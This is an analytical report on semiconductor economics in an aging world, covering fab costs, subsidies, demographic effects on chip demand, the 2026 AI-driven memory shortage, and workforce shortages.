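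A large fab can draw 100 megawatts, according to Quartz, which would cost about $88 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the newest fabs use several times as much, electricity is a small expense beside $6 billion for depreciation and capital. Materials, chemicals, tool maintenance and energy make up over 60 percent of running costs, according to Patel and Ahmad, and most of these cost about the same in every country.

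### What happens when sales fall by 10 percent

If the fab in the example sells 540,000 wafers instead of 600,000, it saves only $200 million, because most of its costs do not depend on output. It still needs $11.8 billion in revenue, so it must charge about $21,850 per wafer, 9.3 percent more than before.

If customers refuse to pay more than $20,000, revenue falls $1 billion short, and the investors' yearly return drops from $3 billion to $2 billion, or from 10 percent to 6.7 percent. They would keep the fab open because it still earns more than it costs to run, but they would hesitate to finance the next one. This is the serious version of the argument that a shrinking market could stop chip progress, and it applies to companies that earn little more than their costs.

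TSMC is in a much better position. At $30,000 a wafer, sales could fall by 37 percent before the fab in the example dropped below its minimum revenue. Population decline would shrink the market slowly. If the number of buyers fell by 0.7 percent a year, the rate of the steepest national declines Scott Alexander discussed, the market would take about fifteen years to shrink by 10 percent, and each buyer might well spend more in the meantime.

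Rising fab costs affect chipmakers faster than population decline does. IBS estimated a 40 percent increase in fab costs between two nodes that TSMC introduced about three years apart. In the example, that increase would add $2.4 billion a year for depreciation and capital, raising the minimum revenue by 20 percent. Even with a constant population, chipmakers need rapidly growing revenue to keep introducing new nodes.

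### Fewer and larger companies

The industry has kept up with these costs partly by concentrating production in fewer companies. More than twenty companies ran leading-edge fabs around 2001, but only three did by 2026. GlobalFoundries, one of the largest foundries, gave up developing a 7-nanometer process in 2018.

Concentration lowers costs because a foundry with many customers can spread its research over more wafers and keep its machines busy. When phone makers order less, it can sell the capacity to other customers. In the example, the research charge of $2 billion might be one fab's share of an $8 billion program that supports four fabs. A rival with a single fab would have to pay the full $8 billion, so it would need $18 billion a year, or $30,000 a wafer, and would earn nothing above its minimum at the IBS price. If it also filled only half of its capacity, it would need about $57,000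 a wafer.

The rising cost of fabs helps explain why chip companies stopped building their own. Conversable Economist describes how Nvidia and Qualcomm could specialize in design and use manufacturing technology that only very large companies like Intel could once afford.

But TSMC has almost used up this source of savings. If it took over the roughly 10 percent of advanced chips that its rivals make, it could spread its research over about 11 percent more wafers, which would reduce the minimum revenue per wafer in the example by less than 2 percent. The next node would raise that minimum by ten times as much. TSMC could also raise prices more easily if its last competitors left, so its customers and their governments have reasons to keep Samsung and Intel in business.

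Chipmakers can also introduce new nodes less often. Intel responded to the slowing of Moore's law by using equipment for longer and spreading depreciation over more years, according to a blog from the design software company Cadence. Spreading depreciation saves no money by itself, but a fab that stays useful for 15 years instead of 10 would need $1 billion less revenue a year in the example. TSMC also took longer than its usual two years between major nodes when it moved from 5 to 3 nanometers. A smaller market would probably lengthen the gaps between nodes well before anyone stopped building fabs.

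Predictions that fab costs would ruin the industry have a poor record. G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights, recalls that people complained in the 1970s when the price of a fab approached $10 million, less than many single tools cost today. In *Design Costs too high?* he argues that the queue of companies waiting to buy tools proves the complaint wrong. The queue shows that buyers expect to earn their money back at current demand, but it is weak evidence of whether they could do so in a market that had stopped growing. Chipmakers have so far faced such a market only for short periods.

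### Hutcheson's claim that shrinking no longer cuts costs

For most of the industry's history, chipmakers could pay for expensive fabs by making each transistor cheaper. Lower prices led more people to buy electronics, and the extra sales paid for the next fab. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argued that the economics behind rising fab costs had lowered the cost per transistor.

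In October 2025 Hutcheson, who describes himself as a lifelong champion of Moore's law, declared this part of it dead. He wrote in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that the cost of each unit of wafer area now rises faster than the number of transistors that fit on it, because manufacturing keeps getting more complex. The public summary has no figures, but other sources allow a rough check.

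The cost of a transistor is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. Patel and Ahmad estimated that 3-nanometer wafers cost about 35 percent more than 5-nanometer ones. In the best case, transistor density rose by 56 percent, so the cost of a transistor fell by about 13 percent. They called this the weakest improvement from a major node in over fifty years. Most chips gain much less density, because memory cells and analog circuits hardly shrink. With a gain of 30 percent, which they thought more typical, a transistor became about 4 percent more expensive.

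The step to 2 nanometers looks worse, because IBS expected costs to rise by about 50 percent while TSMC advertised a density gain of only about 15 percent, which would make a transistor about 30 percent more expensive. TSMC promises at least 20 percent more density in logic circuits for its 1.4-nanometer process, so cost per transistor will rise again if wafer prices increase by much more than 20 percent. The IBS figure is an old forecast, and the real price depends on what TSMC charges, but Hutcheson is probably right about typical chips from 3 nanometers onward.

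He does not conclude that progress will stop. Buyers now pay for chips that are faster or use less power, and the 1.4-nanometer process should cut power use by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, which is valuable to a data center that can't get more electricity. Chipmakers used to pay for new fabs by selling cheaper transistors to more people, but now depend more on customers who will pay higher prices for better chips. High-performance computing, most of it for AI and data centers, brought in 57 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

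### Whether aging will make capital more expensive

TSMC expected to spend up to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. *台積電擬砸226億美元 德州再建2奈米廠* (羅, 2026) reports that, according to the company's finance chief, spending from 2026 to 2028 will be clearly higher than in the previous three years. TSMC pays for most of this from its own profits, so it does not have to borrow at market rates. But interest rates still influence which projects it approves. When it compares sites, it considers the return on invested capital and how long the investment takes to recover, as 黃 reports from the Texas application. Weaker companies such as Intel, and new ones such as Japan's Rapidus, rely more on outside funding, so high rates would hurt them sooner.

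Zeihan's claim that retiring baby boomers have already made capital scarce rests on weak evidence, but *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020), by the economists Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan, makes a more careful version of the argument. From about 1990, they argue, China and eastern Europe joined the world economy while the large postwar generation was working. The additional workers kept wages and inflation low, and people saving for retirement provided plenty of capital. In their account, aging reverses these effects. Retired people consume without producing and draw on their savings, so total saving falls. Investment falls less, because companies buy machines to replace missing workers and old people stay in their houses, so interest rates rise.

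Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Frédéric Martenet and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Demographics, Wealth, and Global Imbalances in the Twenty-First Century* (2021). They used household surveys from 25 countries to measure how much wealth people hold at each age, then applied those amounts to population forecasts. Older people own much more than young adults and spend it slowly, so an older population holds more wealth relative to its income, which pushes returns down. They expected the average return to fall by a little over one percentage point by 2100.

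A fall in saving need not make capital scarce, because an economy that grows more slowly also needs less new capital. Suppose a country has $400 of capital for every $100 it produces in a year. If its economy grows by 3 percent a year, it must add $12 of capital annually to keep that ratio. If growth slows to 1 percent because the workforce has stopped growing, it needs to add only $4, so saving could fall by two thirds without causing a shortage. Goodhart and Pradhan argue that companies will need more capital per worker when labor is scarce. That is plausible for chipmakers that are automating, but the increase would have to be very large to cancel the effect of slower growth.

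Japan is the obvious test because it aged before anyone else and had interest rates near zero for about 25 years. Goodhart and Pradhan answer that Japanese companies could invest in countries with plenty of young workers, and that the whole world cannot do the same. This is a fair point about wages, but it also means that Japan provides no positive evidence for their prediction. The rise in rates after 2021 does not settle the question, because central banks were fighting inflation. Auclert and colleagues have the better case because they base it on what older people own.

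In the example, a two-point rise in the cost of capital would add $600 million a year to costs and raise the minimum price of a wafer by 5 percent, to $21,000. Two points is a guess at what Goodhart and Pradhan's case might mean. A fall of 1.2 points, close to the estimate by Auclert and colleagues, would lower the price by 3 percent, to $19,400. The two prices differ by about $1,600 a wafer, much less than the cost increase from one new node. The cost of capital would have to rise by about 3.7 points to raise the price as much as a 10 percent fall in sales would.

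Government borrowing may affect interest rates more than private saving does. In a 2025 paper for the Federal Reserve's conference at Jackson Hole, Auclert, Malmberg, Rognlie and Ludwig Straub argued that aging will keep raising the demand for safe assets, but that governments could issue more than enough debt to meet it. If governments borrow to pay for pensions and health care instead of raising taxes or cutting benefits, interest rates could rise even though older people hold more wealth.

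### Chip subsidies beside pensions and health care

Subsidies affect the economics of a fab more than any likely change in interest rates would. The United States raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. On a $30 billion fab, the full credit is worth $10.5 billion and would lower the minimum revenue in the example from $12 billion to $9.9 billion a year. High American building costs would add about a quarter to the price of the same fab, but the credit more than makes up for that.

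The US government also awarded grants of up to $6.6 billion to TSMC for Arizona and up to $7.86 billion to Intel, according to Quartz. Local tax breaks are smaller. According to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026), TSMC would save an estimated $354.1 million in school taxes on its Texas fab. That is 1.6 percent of the planned investment, but TSMC told the state that Texas would be at a clear disadvantage to Arizona without this relief. Companies applying for tax breaks have an incentive to make such claims, and TSMC had not made a final decision by late November.

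Japan has given individual fabs especially large subsidies, covering about 40 percent of the cost of TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto. South Korea gives large chipmakers a 20 percent tax credit for investment in facilities. Taiwan gives a 25 percent credit for research spending, but its main credit for equipment is only 5 percent.

These programs are small compared with the expected growth in spending on old people. The table's long-run figures come from the US Congressional Budget Office (March 2025), South Korea's finance ministry (September 2025) and the Japanese government (2018). They cover different periods and kinds of spending, so sizes can be compared only within each country.

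| Country | Main chip program | Size relative to the economy | Growth in pension and health spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $52.7 billion over five years, plus tax credits | about 0.03% of GDP a year without the credits | Social Security and the main health programs: from 11% of GDP in 2025 to about 14% in 2055 |
| South Korea | 33 trillion won package announced in 2025, much of it loans | about 1.2% of one year's GDP in total | All legally required spending, including pensions and health: from 13.7% of GDP in 2025 to 23.3% in 2065 |
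| Japan | ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | about 0.2% of GDP a year | Social security benefits: from 21.5% of GDP in 2018 to about 24% in 2040 |
| Taiwan | NT$300 billion over ten years, plus tax credits | about 0.1% of GDP a year | Labor insurance fund alone: a state contribution of about NT$130 billion in 2025 |

In the United States, the projected growth in pension and health spending is nearly a hundred times the yearly cost of the CHIPS Act program. Japan's expected increase is about ¥15 trillion a year at today's GDP, more than its entire chip program will cost over about seven years. South Korea has the hardest problem because its required spending will grow by almost a tenth of GDP while its workforce shrinks by a third.

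These numbers support two opposite predictions. Chip subsidies cost so little that any of these governments could keep paying them if it thought them important for security. But they are optional, unlike pensions, so a finance minister looking for savings could cut them first. The recent American experience fits neither prediction well. The government voided up to $7.4 billion of CHIPS Act funding, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, but Congress made the tax credit more generous the same year. Pension costs caused neither decision.

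Taiwan depends least on subsidies, because TSMC pays far more in tax than it receives in support. Strong tax revenue, much of it from the chip boom, allowed the government to give every resident NT$10,000 in 2025. The payments cost nearly as much as eight years of the government's chip program. For now, chip profits are helping Taiwan pay for its aging population, so a long slump in chip sales would make its pensions harder to afford.

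## Where chip revenue comes from and how it depends on population

A chipmaker's revenue equals the number of people in its market times its sales per person. Population decline directly reduces only the number of people, and most revenue growth over the past twenty years has come from rising sales per person.

### World chip sales since 2005

Chip companies report their sales to their own non-profit, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS). They sold $795.6 billion of chips in 2025, according to WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade group, publishes the same data every month, and the total for 2024 comes from its *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025*. WSTS expects sales of $1,803.2 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor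 Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The population figures are the United Nations' 2024 estimates.

| Year | World chip sales | World population | Sales per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $227.5 billion | 6.59 billion | $35 |
| 2010 | $298.3 billion | 7.02 billion | $42 |
| 2015 | $335.2 billion | 7.47 billion | $45 |
| 2020 | $440.4 billion | 7.89 billion | $56 |
| 2024 | $630.5 billion | 8.16 billion | $77 |
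| 2025 | $795.6 billion | 8.23 billion | $97 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1,803.2 billion | 8.30 billion | $217 |

Global chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2020 (Chen, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, 2026). October sales were $182.69 billion, 149.9 percent above October 2025 (IT之家, *SIA & WSTS：全球半导体产业连续 20 个月扩张，10 月销售额环比增长 5.9%*, 2026). In October 2022, when the industry was in a slump, sales were $46.9 billion, about a quarter of the October 2026 figure (SIA, *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 0.3% Month-to-Month in October*, 2022).

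Annual chip sales fell by 32 percent in 2001, 9 percent in 2009, 12 percent in 2019 and 8 percent in 2023. World population grew in all four years, so population decline did not cause any of these falls.

Forecasters have also struggled to predict the boom. In March 2026 WSTS expected sales for the year to approach $1 trillion. It raised its forecast to $1.51 trillion in June (*Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026*, 2026) and to $1.655 trillion in August (WSTS, 2026). By December its forecast was about $800 billion higher than in March, an increase as large as the entire 2025 market. The consultancy Deloitte predicted in its *semiconductor industry outlook* that annual sales would probably reach $2 trillion by 2036, but WSTS now expects them to pass that level in 2027.

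### Phones, computers, cars and data centers

In 2024, computers (including AI servers) accounted for 34.9 percent of chip sales by value and communications (mostly phones) for 33.0 percent. Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, a summary compiled by software, quotes these figures from the SIA. The remaining third came from chips for cars (roughly a tenth of all sales), factories, household electronics and government equipment.

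Chip sales have since shifted sharply toward computers. WSTS found that sales of chips for computers grew by more than 60 percent in 2025, compared with 15 percent for government uses and 5 percent for industry. If computer chip sales were about $220 billion in 2024, they rose by over $130 billion in 2025, which was about four fifths of the whole market's growth.

"Computers" covers both home PCs and data centers. The research firm Gartner (2026), which counts AI separately, expects AI data centers to account for 36.5 percent of chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53 percent by 2030. Deloitte puts AI chips at roughly half of revenue, but it used an older forecast of total revenue for the year, $975 billion compared with Gartner's $1,555 billion. The two estimates are closer in dollars, at about $490 billion for Deloitte and $570 billion for Gartner. Deloitte adds that AI chips make up less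 than 0.2 percent of chips sold.

The figures below, from the annual results of TSMC and Nvidia, show how quickly their customers have changed. TSMC's high-performance computing category includes processors for PCs as well as data centers. Nvidia's financial year ends in January.

| Company and year | Revenue | Data centers or high-performance computing | Consumers | Cars | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
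| TSMC, 2020 | $45.5 billion | 33% | 48% (phones) | 3% | 16% |
| TSMC, 2025 | $122.4 billion | 58% | 29% (phones) | 5% | 8% |
| Nvidia, year to January 2020 | $10.9 billion | 27% | 51% (games) | 6% | 16% |
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $215.9 billion | 90% | 7% (games) | 1% | 2% |

TSMC's phone revenue fell as a share of its total revenue but grew from about $22 billion to $35 billion over five years. Worldwide phone shipments stayed at a little under 1.3 billion a year, so the increase of about 60 percent came from more expensive chips in each phone. Revenue in the consumer market was already growing faster than the number of buyers, and AI has widened the gap.

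### Splitting growth into people and spending per person

Sales equal population times sales per person, so the growth of sales is the product of the growth of each:

S₁/S₀ = (N₁/N₀) × (s₁/s₀)

World chip sales equal world population times sales per person. From 2005 to 2025, sales rose by a factor of 3.50, or 6.5 percent a year. Population rose by a factor of 1.25, or 1.1 percent a year, and sales per person rose by a factor of 2.80, or 5.3 percent a year.

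Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which makes it possible to assign each part a share of the growth:

ln 3.50 = ln 1.25 + ln 2.80, or 1.25 = 0.22 + 1.03

Population growth therefore accounts for about 18 percent of the growth in chip sales over those twenty years. If the calculation stops in 2024, before the steepest part of the AI boom, the share is 21 percent. For the single year from 2025 to 2026 it is about 1 percent. (All of these are in current dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2025, so nearly half of the 5.3 percent is inflation.)

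If world population had shrunk by 0.5 percent a year since 2005, it would have fallen by about 10 percent by 2025. With the same growth in sales per person, chip sales would have grown by 4.8 percent a year instead of 6.5 percent. They would have reached $576 billion in 2025, 28 percent less than the actual $796 billion, and would not have reached $796 billion until around 2032, about seven years later.

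A loss of 28 percent is serious for an industry with high fixed costs, but the market is still two and a half times its starting size. The next table gives the size of the market after twenty years as a multiple of its starting size, and shows that the result depends much more on spending than on population.

| Yearly growth in sales per person | Population grows 1.1% a year | Population shrinks 0.5% a year |
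|---|---|---|
| 5.3%, as in 2005–2025 | 3.50 | 2.53 |
| 2.5%, about the rate of inflation | 2.05 | 1.48 |
| None | 1.25 | 0.90 |

If the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the chip market grows in dollars as long as sales per person rise by slightly more than 0.5 percent a year. For the market to grow after inflation, sales per person must rise by about 3 percent a year. Their growth comfortably exceeded that rate over 2005 to 2025 as a whole, but was only 1.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2015. If growth stayed that slow for a long period while the population shrank, chipmakers' revenue after inflation would fall every year.

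The calculation assumes that population does not affect spending per person. It might, since fewer researchers could slow income growth and give people fewer reasons to replace old devices. The calculation also treats every person as an average buyer, which is a less accurate assumption.

### Where the buyers live and what they earn

A chip-exporting country's own population hardly affects its chip sales. Taiwan has about 0.3 percent of the world's people, and its projected loss of about 11 million people by 2075 is no more than the world now adds in about two months. Even if Taiwanese people bought five times as many chips as the world average, halving Taiwan's population would remove only about 0.7 percent of world demand, spread over half a century. TSMC gets about three quarters of its revenue from companies based in North America, and those companies sell to the whole world.

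In Japan, too, population decline cannot explain recent changes in chip sales. The population falls by about half a percent a year. Chip sales fell by 4.3 percent in 2025, according to WSTS, but in October 2026 they were 84 percent higher than a year earlier, according to IT之家. These statistics also record where equipment makers buy chips, which may be far from where people use the finished products.

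Income matters for world demand because people in rich countries buy many more chips than people in poor ones. In an invented example, 1.2 billion people in rich countries each account for $400 of chips a year and 7 billion others each account for $45, for a total of $795 billion. If the rich group shrinks by 10 percent and the other group grows by 10 percent, the world gains 580 million people, but chip sales fall by 2 percent. If 700 million of the poorer people raise their spending from $45 to $145, the market gains $70 billion, which is more than the $48 billion lost when the rich group shrank.

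The 18 percent that the formula assigns to population is probably too high, because most of the people added between 2005 and 2025 live in low-income countries. The future also looks a little worse for the same reason, since the countries that will shrink first, including Japan, South Korea, China and much of Europe, contain a large share of the customers for expensive electronics, while most new customers will be in South Asia and Africa. Chip demand in the 2050s depends heavily on how fast incomes rise in those two regions.

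### How aging changes spending on electronics

Older people are less likely to own the newest devices, but the gap has shrunk quickly. In Pew Research Center surveys, 13 percent of Americans aged 65 and over had a smartphone in 2012, 61 percent in 2021 and 79 percent in 2024. In 2024, 98 percent of adults under 30 had one. Much of the earlier gap came from generational habits, since people who used smartphones at 55 mostly kept using them at 65.

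Even if the remaining gap in smartphone ownership between younger and older adults were permanent, aging would reduce overall ownership only slightly. If 95 percent of younger adults and 79 percent of older ones own a smartphone, doubling the share of older adults from 20 to 40 percent lowers overall ownership from about 92 to 89 percent. Ownership is an imperfect guide to revenue, though, because an older person may keep the same phone for longer or choose a cheaper one.

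Spending per person also falls less with age than spending per household. In the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 2023, households headed by someone aged 65 or over spent about $60,000, compared with about $97,000 for those headed by someone aged 45 to 54. But the older households had about one person fewer, so spending per person was similar. Retired people spend a larger share of their money on health care, which also uses chips, though few from the most advanced fabs. Aging alone is unlikely to change chip demand by more than a few percent.

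### The memory shortage

In 2026 AI companies began to crowd ordinary consumers out of the memory market. High-bandwidth memory uses the same kinds of wafers and machines as ordinary memory, but Micron, one of the three large producers, has said that it needs about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of data. When SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron moved capacity to AI servers, they had less left for phones and PCs. 驱动之家's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026) reports that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the high-bandwidth memory they could make in 2026 and that some customers were already reserving supply for 2027 and 2028.

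The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and fixed AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 14 percent in 2026 and PC shipments by 13.9 percent.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
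| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | about 180 million |

(Gangwar prints 1.0 billion phones for 2026. The table uses the 1.09 billion in 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), which fits the percentages. Prices for 2025 and 2026 and the PC figure for 2025 follow from IDC's growth rates.)

If the population declined by 0.5 percent a year, the number of phone buyers would take thirty years to fall by 14 percent. The memory shortage reduced smartphone shipments by the same percentage in one year. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments fell 22 percent, the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

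The losses also went against population trends. In May, IDC (2026) expected phone shipments to fall by 23 percent in the Middle East and Africa, where population is growing fastest, but by only 6.3 percent in North America. Most North American buyers choose phones above $800, so higher memory prices matter less to them, but they can stop many people in poorer countries from buying a phone at all. A young and growing population adds little to chipmakers' revenue if richer customers can outbid it.

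Phone makers' revenue should nevertheless rise by about 11 percent in 2026, because IDC expects the average price to rise by 28.7 percent while shipments fall by 14 percent. In February, IDC (2026) had expected revenue to fall by 0.5 percent, because it foresaw most of the drop in shipments but not how much prices would rise.

Much of the growth in chip sales in 2026 also comes from higher prices. WSTS expects memory sales to rise 344.8 percent to $1.02 trillion and sales of logic chips, which include AI processors, to rise 55 percent to $464.5 billion, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). Memory accounts for almost four fifths of the year's growth, and memory makers could not have quadrupled their output in a year. Goldman Sachs put the supply shortfall at only about 5 percent, the largest since 2011, according to 驱动之家. A shortage of that size could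 multiply prices because a company that has already paid for AI processors cannot use them without memory. Prices could fall just as steeply if supply exceeded demand by a few percent.

The $217 of chips per person in 2026 is therefore a poor starting point for long-run forecasts. Gartner expects non-memory chip sales to grow by 21.9 percent, from $589 billion to $718 billion. That is still more than three times the average growth rate since 2005, so sales are booming even without the spike in memory prices.

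### Whether AI has freed chip revenue from head counts

Judging by 2026 alone, chip revenue no longer depends on the number of consumers. The industry more than doubled its sales while selling to fewer phone and PC buyers. The money came from a few companies. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centers. Nvidia reported that four direct customers provided 61 percent of its revenue in the quarter ending in October 2025, though some of these were server makers buying for others.

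Chips make up more than half of capital spending on AI data centers, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). If one company canceled a $100 billion data-center program, chipmakers would lose over $50 billion in revenue, as much as 500 million average people accounted for in 2025. The industry now depends less on population, which changes slowly and predictably, than on spending decisions that a few boards can reverse within a year.

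These companies can spend more than they earn for a while, but eventually their income has to cover the spending. Suppose AI companies buy $570 billion of chips every year, Gartner's figure for 2026, use them for five years and need a 10 percent return. After five years, they must earn about $570 billion a year to replace worn-out or outdated chips and about $170 billion a year for their investors. The total is about $740 billion a year before they pay for buildings, electricity or staff.

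OpenAI, the industry's best-known seller, is far from that scale. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and two months are too short to establish a trend. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). Customers therefore covered slightly less than half of its costs, and investors covered the rest. OpenAI is one of several large sellers, and Google and Meta also earn money from AI through advertising, but their accounts do not report that income separately.

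Population matters again if consumers have to repay the investment. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users and earns about $42 a year per user, including what businesses pay. Collecting $740 billion from the same number of people would require over $600 from each, more than most of the world's population could afford. With fewer users, each would have to pay even more.

Paid work is a much larger source of money. Workers worldwide earn very roughly $60 trillion a year. If AI companies charged half as much as the people they replaced, they would bring in $740 billion by doing about 2.5 percent of the world's paid work, by value. This market depends on total wages. A shortage of workers that pushed up wages would make AI more attractive to employers, so aging could increase demand for AI chips.

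There is little evidence yet that AI is earning money on this scale by making the economy more productive. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The 0.3 percent figure is small partly because most of the money goes to imports, which add to the sales of Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers but not to US GDP. His remark about productivity is more worrying for these chipmakers, because their customers would need productivity gains to recover what they spend on chips.

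Businesses often need years to reorganize around a new technology, so weak gains in 2026 do not rule out large ones by 2030. Even when AI does paid work, the money ultimately comes from customers. If an AI system writes software for a bank, the bank pays for it out of what its own customers pay. Chip revenue in an economy full of AI would therefore depend on total income, which can grow while population shrinks if output per person grows faster than population falls. Chipmakers no longer depend on the number of buyers, but they still need people with money to spend.

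### What happens to fab funding if AI spending falls

Chipmakers are investing as if the boom will last. They bought $48.84 billion of manufacturing equipment in the third quarter of 2026, the third record quarter in a row, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). SEMI, the equipment makers' association, links Taiwan's spending to advanced capacity for AI and South Korea's to advanced memory, so a fall in AI spending would hit both countries first.

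Memory makers have the most to lose. If memory revenue fell from Gartner's $837 billion for 2026 to its 2025 level of $220 billion and nothing else changed, world chip sales would fall by 40 percent. A population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year would take a century to reduce sales by as much. Investors are already nervous. EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026) reported that an index of chip company shares fell by 12.25 percent two days after the SIA announced record September sales.

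Suppose half the output of the $30 billion fab from the earlier example goes to AI, and those orders halve. The fab then sells 25 percent fewer wafers. If the price also drops 20 percent, annual revenue falls from $18 billion to $10.8 billion, below the minimum of about $11.5 billion at that output. The owner would probably postpone the next fab.

Chipmakers cut investment in the last downturn but kept developing new nodes. Memory sales fell by about 29 percent in 2023, and SK Hynix had announced plans to cut its investment by more than half. TSMC, which had more varied customers, reduced its capital spending from about $36 billion to $30 billion and still began making 2-nanometer chips in volume in 2025. A fall in AI spending would be larger, but it would probably also delay new nodes rather than end them, unless it lasted for many years.

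Phone and PC buyers could take up some of the capacity that AI companies gave up. Cheaper memory would make phones under $200 possible again, and IDC expects over 300 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025, which will leave many people waiting to replace old ones. PC makers may get less relief. Analysts expect no rebound in PC sales even if AI demand cools (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). Consumers could not replace AI companies as buyers of high-bandwidth memory or the most expensive processors.

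Population would matter more after such a fall, because chipmakers would again depend on consumer spending, which grows more slowly. From 2005 to 2024, sales per person grew by 4.3 percent a year. Population grew by 1.1 percent a year, so total sales grew by 5.5 percent. If population had shrunk by 0.5 percent a year instead, total sales would have grown by 3.8 percent. In the fab example, a new node raises the minimum revenue by 20 percent. Sales take 3.4 years to grow that much at the faster rate and 4.9 years at the slower one. If chipmakers waited for the market to grow before each new node, a shrinking population would lengthen the wait by about a year and a half.

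## The workers chipmaking needs and the forecast shortages

A fab needs workers who know its machines, even when demand is strong and capital is cheap. Since 2022, governments, trade groups and consultants have forecast shortages ranging from tens of thousands of workers to more than 150,000 in a single country. Planned fabs and staff turnover explain most of these shortages up to about 2031. Falling births could matter much more in the late 2030s and 2040s, which the forecasts do not cover.

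### Jobs in a fab and how long they take to learn

Process engineers design the steps that turn a blank wafer into chips, and adjust them until few chips come out defective. Equipment engineers each look after one type of machine, such as etching tools, and work out why a machine has drifted from its settings. Technicians install, calibrate and repair the machines, and operators run the production line.

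The U.S. training times below come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Chipping Away* (2023), which the consultancy Oxford Economics prepared, and *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a report from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University.

| Job | Education after high school | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Process or equipment engineer | 4 to 10 years, from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate | 1 to 2 years for engineers new to chips |
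| Technician | Usually 6 months to 2 years | Practice on the employer's own machines |
| Operator | Often none | Short courses, then learning on the job |

The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that technicians hold about half of American chip manufacturing jobs and engineers about a fifth. Chip design employs hardly any technicians.

Industry representatives told Karsten and Koslosky that they worried less about technicians than about people with advanced degrees, because a college can train technicians fast enough to respond to a new fab. Technicians trained too early, however, may not find work. Over 900 people completed a ten-day course that Intel and TSMC helped set up at community colleges near Phoenix. Many of the graduates who answered a survey were still looking for work because employers had slowed their hiring, even though forecasters were predicting a national shortage.

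Engineers are harder to train quickly, partly because universities cannot afford the chipmaking machines. Upgrading a university's training fab to 200-millimeter wafers, an older size, costs about $80 million up front and another $80 million a year. Only one American university, in Albany, has a leading-edge facility for the 300-millimeter wafers that advanced fabs use.

Much of the necessary knowledge therefore exists only inside working fabs. Samsung and SK Hynix plan four memory fabs in southwestern South Korea, far from their main sites around Seoul. Lee (2026), in *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects*, quotes an engineering professor who considers moving existing staff "practically the only way" to supply the expertise. More graduates would not provide that expertise in the first few years, whatever the birth rate.

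### The size and age of the workforce

National counts differ in what they include, so the table gives only rough sizes. The non-U.S. figures come from government and industry estimates.

| Country | People in the chip industry | Age |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 342,000 in 2026 | About a third are 55 or older |
| Taiwan | roughly 300,000, including about 80,000 at TSMC | TSMC's average is in the late thirties |
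| South Korea | about 177,000 in 2021 | |
| China | about 600,000 in 2022 | |
| Japan | | Workers aged 25 to 44 in electronic parts and devices fell from 380,000 in 2010 to 240,000 in 2021 |

Employment in American chip manufacturing has fallen 43 percent since its peak in 2000, according to *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* (Wiseman, Jay and colleagues, 2024), an article from the consultancy McKinsey. It fell because companies moved production to Asia and automated much of what remained. A lack of people cannot explain the decline, since the working-age population grew over that period.

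An industry that recruits few people for twenty years ends up with an old workforce in any country. Europe may be the clearest example. SEMI's *European Chips Skills Academy Publishes 2025 Skills Strategy Report* (2025) projects that nearly 30 percent of the European chip workforce will retire by 2030, and attributes the shortage there to aging staff and too few new entrants. If people worked for 40 years and the workforce had equal numbers at every age, only 12.5 percent would retire in five years. The expected retirements create a need for young workers, but weak hiring in the 1990s and 2000s probably contributed as much to them as low birth rates did.

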